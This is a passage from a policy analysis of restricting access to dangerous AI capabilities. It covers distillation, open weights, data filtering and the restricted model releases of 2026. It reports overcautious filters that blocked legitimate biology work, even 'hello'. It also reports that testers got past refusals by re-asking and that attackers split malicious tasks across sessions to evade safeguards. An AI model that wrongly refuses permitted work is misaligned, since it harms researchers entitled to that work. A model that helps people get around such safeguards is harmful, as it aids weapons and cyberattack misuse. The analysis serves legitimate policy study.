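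People can also copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities and used 3 per cent as much computing power, according to Epoch's newsletter. Customers who buy access to a model can therefore use its outputs to train an imitation, unless the company selling access detects and stops them.

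MIRI's rates in the table include distilled models by design, because developers will by default use existing models to train new ones. The rates come from years when almost anyone could pay to question the best models. If a company gave a model only to a few vetted defenders, imitators would have far fewer answers to learn from and might take longer to match it than those rates suggest. They could still learn from public models, and knowing that the capability is possible would encourage them to pursue it.

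Copying may work less well for the most dangerous skills. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. Filters on closed models may block so many answers about attacks that an imitator has little of that material to train on.

Specialised models shorten the time a restriction can hold because the first one costs less to build. A model that did one dangerous task well might, like AlphaFold, need far less computing power than a general one. If the first such model cost $1 million and the cost then fell threefold each year, $100,000 would be enough to build one after 2.1 years. If the cost fell 60-fold each year, it would take about seven months. General models are also getting smaller. Puri analysed more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach one modest benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that benchmarks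 can exaggerate how useful a small model is.

Safeguards do little to prolong a restriction after a developer publishes a model's weights, because people can remove the safeguards and sometimes don't need to. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of UK AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks at all.

### What could make a restriction last longer

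Under the formula, a measure that makes a capability *k* times as expensive for an attacker adds ln(*k*) ÷ ln(*r*) years, where *r* is the factor by which the cost falls each year, whatever the first model cost. If chip controls tripled the price that a smuggler's customer pays for computing power, they would add a year at a rate of 3, less than five months at 16, and about three months at 60. Slowing the fall in cost has a larger effect because it lengthens the whole wait. Cutting the rate from 16 to 4 would double the time in the example from 2.5 years to 5.

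The evidence that chip controls delay developers from reaching a fixed level of capability is indirect. Controls can probably reduce the number of developers able to train models close to the frontier, including those who might publish them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* partly supports this. It finds that some of the most valuable advances in algorithms help only with a great deal of computing power, so a developer short of chips would benefit less from them.

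But Scher points out that researchers can develop many improvements on hardware that inspectors would probably never find. Despite American controls on chip exports, Chinese companies publish many of the best open models, which trail the leading models by months rather than years. This suggests that the controls alone cannot create a gap of several years. It doesn't prove that they failed, because nobody knows how far behind the companies would be without them.

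Agreements among developers or states could slow the fall in cost itself, for example by keeping new training methods secret. Secrecy can delay the spread of a method by a few years. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, secretly devised a method of encryption that three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented independently and published in 1977. AI researchers are more numerous and better funded than cryptographers were then, so rediscovery might now take less time.

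In theory, a verified ban on frontier research would have the largest effect. If it slowed progress to a tenth of its old pace, matching the top of Scher's range for how much research effort would remain, the 2.5 years in the example would become 25. Nobody has tested whether progress would slow that much, and the remaining researchers might be unusually productive. Scher also lists reviewing papers before publication and stopping the spread of algorithms and data.

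Existing voluntary arrangements are much narrower and leave out the most common route. The White House has a framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed models, but it reportedly does not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Withholding open weights is supported by more direct evidence than any other measure. The present lag of four to eight months exists because the companies with the best models do not publish them. If the leading open developers also stopped publishing, attackers would have to wait for a developer with less money to release a comparable model. With a tenth of the budget, that developer would take an extra 2.1 years if the cost of matching a given model falls by a factor of 3 each year, ten months if it falls by a factor of 16, and just under seven months if it falls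 by a factor of 60.

A restriction works only while every capable developer keeps its weights private. If there are ten such developers and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all ten do is 35 per cent. Some companies that usually publish their weights already keep certain models private. Epoch's data list several of the strongest Qwen models from Alibaba, a major Chinese publisher of open weights, as available only through the company's servers, though Alibaba may have commercial reasons for this.

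Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training text so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated tasks, and they resisted attempts to restore the knowledge even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. Filtering protects an open model much better than refusal training does, because an attacker has to teach the model something new instead of uncovering knowledge it already contains.

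Filtering has limits. The experiment used small models, which could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it along with a question. A larger model might also infer some of the missing knowledge from general biology. Filtering is less suited to preventing hacking, because finding a flaw in software takes largely the same knowledge as writing and repairing it.

If filtering training data works on larger models, a developer could publish the weights of a capable model that lacks the most dangerous biological knowledge, and far fewer legitimate users would lose access. But every developer that publishes a sufficiently capable model would have to filter its data, because attackers would choose a model trained without filtering.

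## What the restricted releases of 2026 show

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each kept a highly capable model, or its most dangerous abilities, from the general public. Their experience is useful evidence of how such restrictions hinder legitimate users. The restrictions have also started a dispute between companies and the United States government over who should control access.

### The precedent of GPT-2

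OpenAI had held back a model before. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It then released larger versions in stages. Two graduate students published a replica of the full model in August, and OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

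The fear that GPT-2 would bring a wave of propaganda was more premature than mistaken. No such wave followed the model's release, and critics of restriction often cite it as a case of a developer exaggerating its product's power. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that state propaganda institutions were among the users whose operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

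When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, it was guessing what people might do with better machine-written text. By 2026, developers could test models for the abilities they feared. *Path to Astra* (2026), for example, reports that OpenAI found before release that GPT-6 Astra could discover unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. The GPT-2 case is therefore poor evidence that the 2026 restrictions were false alarms, though it is better evidence of how soon outsiders can reproduce a withheld model.

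### How each release worked

| Model | Restricted from | What the developer restricted | How access changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 16 April | The whole model, to approved users at vetted organisations | Still by application |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | The whole model, to a few trusted partners | An updated version went to vetted American organisations from 1 September |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Most biology and offensive hacking, for all users | Offline from 12 June to 1 July, with fewer blocks from August |
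| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Advanced hacking abilities, to a small group of testers | OpenAI planned to extend these abilities to more defenders |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | The whole model, to selected partners | Open to paying customers from 13 October |

GPT-Rosalind is a model for life-science research, including planning experiments and troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI reserves it for organisations that work to improve human health, do legitimate research and have strong security, and the first customers included Amgen and Moderna, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains that organisations with Enterprise or Business agreements can apply, but only approved users get access.

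Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had safeguards that blocked high-risk work. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went only to trusted partners, starting with the companies in Project Glasswing. Nine weeks earlier, Anthropic had considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general use because no existing safeguards were good enough (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)).

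Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, only the safeguards separate the public version from the restricted one. Anyone who got past them could do with Fable what vetted partners do with Mythos. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, it said that neither its own tests nor those of outside firms had found a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards.

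Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. OpenAI released it widely but gave only a small group of testers access for advanced security work. It planned to extend that access to more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reports that the version OpenAI gave its other approved Daybreak customers allows common defensive tasks. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI judges to be high-risk (OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)).

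Google first released Gemini 4 Argon to selected cybersecurity partners through a programme called Fairwind, which checks organisations, limits access to approved teams and forbids them to resell or share it (Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*). Thirteen days after the announcement, Google opened Argon to developers, companies and paying subscribers. Free users still had to wait (Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*), presumably for commercial reasons, since a terrorist can afford a subscription.

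Among general-purpose models, restrictions on particular abilities lasted longer than restrictions on whole models. The public got a version of a Mythos-class model after nine weeks and Argon after two weeks. But professional biologists still could not use Fable for most of their work in mid-October, four months after its launch.

Developers also lifted restrictions for a different reason from the one Toner gives for an adaptation buffer. Anthropic released Fable when it considered its own safeguards strong enough, whether or not hospitals had fixed their software or governments had stockpiled respirators. The delay has still served its purpose if those safeguards hold, but a few weeks will have done little for the slowest defenders if somebody gets past them or publishes a comparable model without them.

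### What happens when Fable blocks a request

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes the process for Fable 5 and 5.1. Suppose a student asks Fable about virology.

1. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect certain subjects, check the request. They also check everything else the model reads, including stored memory, search results and attached files, so text that the student never typed can cause a block.
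2. If a classifier detects a restricted subject, Fable does not answer. By default the same question goes to a less capable model instead, which is Opus 5 for biology and chemistry and Opus 4.8 for offensive hacking.
3. The student sees a notice that the model has changed, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.
4. The rest of the conversation stays with Opus. The student can switch back to Fable, but the original question is still in the conversation and may cause another block unless the student edits it.
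5. Opus has safeguards too. If they also block the question, the student can reword it. Someone doing defensive security work can apply for verified access to Opus with looser limits.

If a user turns off the automatic switch, a block pauses the conversation. Developers who build products on Fable have to set up the switch themselves.

The classifiers cover four areas: offensive hacking, much of biology, attempts to copy the model through distillation, and a narrow set of tasks in building frontier AI. In every area except hacking, Anthropic charges for requests blocked before Fable has written anything, because it wants to make organised attempts to defeat the safeguards more expensive. Anthropic says false alarm rates are lowest in these three areas, but a biologist whose innocent question is blocked can still pay for both the blocked request and the answer from Opus.

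### What legitimate users lose

Anthropic launched Fable with a crude filter that at first blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Biologists therefore bore much of the burden of an early release that benefited people in other fields.

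A precise filter is hard to build because harmful and useful research can look alike. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone who asks how a toxin works and says they want to develop a medicine may be telling the truth, or may want to make a weapon.

Anthropic admitted at the launch that its safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal". Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)). Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that nearly all his sessions switched from Fable to Opus at the start, even when he had typed only "hello!" (The Executive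 Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*). One user's bug report is not enough to tell how common the problem was.

According to the article's headline, Anthropic says that its safeguards interrupt under 5 per cent of sessions. Even if that figure is accurate, an average can hide much more frequent interruptions for one profession. Suppose that biologists account for 1 per cent of sessions, and that the safeguards interrupt all of theirs and 2 per cent of everyone else's. The overall rate would still be only about 3 per cent. The figure also seems to count every block, including those that stopped somebody dangerous, so it does not measure how often requests are wrongly blocked.

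In August, Anthropic said that a new classifier had cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85 per cent in its tests. In September, it promised in *Made with Fable 5.1* that users of its programming tool would see about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session. How much these reductions matter depends on the starting rates. If the first filter stopped 95 of every 100 biology questions, the new one would still stop about 14.

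Part of the reduction in cybersecurity comes from a rule change by Anthropic, which now lets everyone use Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws, though not to build attacks that exploit them. This helps defenders, but it does not show that the classifier has become better at recognising intent. The 85 per cent figure applies mainly to health questions and elementary biology, and professional research in virology, toxicology and drug design still goes to Opus.

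Two results from Anthropic's tests give an idea of what the remaining limits cost:

- **Programming:** on a test of coding tasks, the model scored 60.9 per cent with the safeguards for vetted users and 55.8 per cent with those for the public. Some of this difference may be chance, but the model was the same.
- **Drug research:** Mythos 5.1 designed proteins meant to attach to 12 chosen targets, a first step in developing many drugs. Outside laboratories found that nearly half of its designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15 per cent. At those rates, a researcher who wants ten working designs has to test about 20 from Mythos, or between 67 and 100 from ordinary methods.

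Blocked biologists get Opus 5 instead, and Anthropic gives no comparable figure for that model, so they could lose much less than the second result suggests. Anthropic also chose which results to publish. But if the result holds up, keeping the model from drug researchers delays medicines, and a count of interrupted sessions doesn't measure that delay.

OpenAI accepts similar drawbacks with Astra. It warns that its checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security, long automated tasks and work seemingly unrelated to hacking. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but in software that connects to Astra directly, the task stops. In return, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model. These figures don't include the effect of OpenAI's other safeguards.

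Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. After complaints about how long it kept user data, Anthropic worked with more than 100 business customers to develop a system in which each customer stores the records on its own cloud servers and, by default, has its own staff do any human review. This should work well when one employee of an honest company misbehaves, but it offers less protection if the company itself means harm, because the reviewers work for that company.

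### Working scientists with unclear aims

Anthropic's September report on misuse includes five case studies of biological research. The users got around regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their work, which included research on infectious diseases and new toxins. Anthropic counted about 35 separate research efforts of possible concern in 30 days of activity, according to the television station KEYT.

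The people in the case studies were "working scientists", and Anthropic wrote that it did not claim they intended harm (Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*). It closed their accounts. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims.

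Anthropic noticed thirty-five efforts in a month on its own service. It may have missed others, and some of those it counted may have been legitimate. Scientists have innocent reasons to hide what they are doing. A scientist in a blocked country has to conceal their location to use Claude at all, and one whose questions keep setting off a filter may reword them just to get an answer.

Intent is also hard to judge because malicious users are rare. Suppose 100,000 biologists use a model and ten of them want to make a weapon. A detection system that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others will flag about 1,009 people, of whom nine are dangerous. Closing all the flagged accounts would shut out about a thousand honest scientists, but leaving them open during an investigation would give the nine more time to use the model.

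Checking credentials would not have solved this problem, because most of the people in the case studies would probably have qualified as real scientists. Also verifying where they worked might have kept them out, but only by excluding whole countries, including all their honest scientists. Anthropic's early access to Mythos 5.1 was similarly limited to American organisations, though the company said it was working with the government to include foreign ones.

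Vetting can still help in ways that a filter cannot. The developer knows a vetted user's name, can question their employer, and can compare their later requests with the purpose they declared. A filter often works from a single request. One Iranian group in Anthropic's report split its work on malware into small, innocent-looking tasks. Claude refused nine in ten of the group's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less reliably when the group spread the work over several sessions.

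Other cases in the report show how attackers could defeat a trusted-access programme. A user in China who was working on a system to intercept torpedoes posed as a supplier to the American defence industry. Criminals stole a company's digital key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A vetted laboratory's account would be even more valuable to thieves, so developers have to keep checking who is using an account after they have approved its owner.

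Closing an account also does not undo the help its user has already received. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. It had built simulation tools that it could run offline, and it kept them after Anthropic banned it.

Apart from one attempt at distillation, none of the misuse in the report involved Fable or Mythos. The other cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, Anthropic's less capable models. That is encouraging, but Fable was available for only about two of the nine months covered, and misusers may have preferred models with weaker safeguards. Questions blocked on Fable also go to Opus. Anthropic says Opus 5 cannot help a would-be attacker as much as Fable could, and the value of Fable's biology safeguards depends on that difference.

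### Who should decide

Developers made most decisions about access in 2026. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center describes US safeguards on frontier models as mostly voluntary, and US oversight of AI and biotechnology as fragmented and slow. After Anthropic published its findings on misuse, Congressman Greg Casar complained that the country was relying on AI companies to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction (Common Dreams).

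Companies know their own models best and can correct mistakes quickly. Anthropic at first limited Fable's help with frontier AI development without telling users. It hid these safeguards because people can probe visible ones for weaknesses, and because hidden ones could be narrower and ready sooner. After developers objected, including the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguards visible. It also narrowed its biology filter within two months of the launch.

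But a company also has its own interests. Two of the four areas that Fable blocks, distillation and frontier AI development, could help a customer compete with Anthropic. Anthropic's safety argument about distillation is reasonable, since a competitor could release the copied abilities without safeguards, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the restriction protects the public and how much protects the business. OpenAI's decisions about which laboratories do beneficial research raise similar doubts, because a large drug company can meet OpenAI's security requirements more easily than a small university can.

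The government's main intervention was much cruder. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own non-citizen staff. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality (The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026)), so it disabled both models for everyone. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to DW, the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

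The government had some reason to worry, because a good enough jailbreak of Fable would have made Anthropic's vetting of Mythos users pointless. But the order had much in common with what Kapoor and Narayanan call an extraordinary intervention. It restricted millions of people because of what a few might do, and took effect before any public process could test the evidence. It also used export controls, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls an escalation in how the United States restricts access to frontier models. Nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous, since a rule based on it restricts a foreign nurse but not a home-grown terrorist.

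Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts (EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)). A licensing law could require developers to show that a model meets published standards before they release it, and let them appeal a refusal. It would also bind companies that do not volunteer. Established developers might benefit too, because they can afford to comply more easily than new competitors.

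Delay is a serious problem for licensing. The restriction on Argon lasted 13 days. A six-month review would have harmed legitimate users far more, and a comparable open model might have appeared before it ended. A law could reduce these problems by setting a deadline and covering only named dangers. Regulators would then need test results they could act on within weeks.

Outside evaluators could supply them. Anthropic and OpenAI already pay or invite outsiders to look for jailbreaks, and UK AISI has tested models from both. But such testers usually give advice that a company may ignore, and those it pays have a reason to please it. They would be more independent if a regulator chose them and received their full results, including the rate of wrongly blocked requests, which developers have little reason to publish. Evaluators with access inside a company could also examine which staff use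 the unrestricted model. That would address a gap in oversight that matters if insiders might use the model to seize power.

Good tests would let evaluators estimate how often a filter stops attackers and how often it stops vaccine researchers, but somebody would still have to make a value judgment about how many blocked researchers to accept for each attacker stopped. When a company decides, researchers can switch to a rival if it has an equally good model. American voters can replace a government that decides badly. A vaccine laboratory in Brazil might depend on the same model but has no vote in either case.
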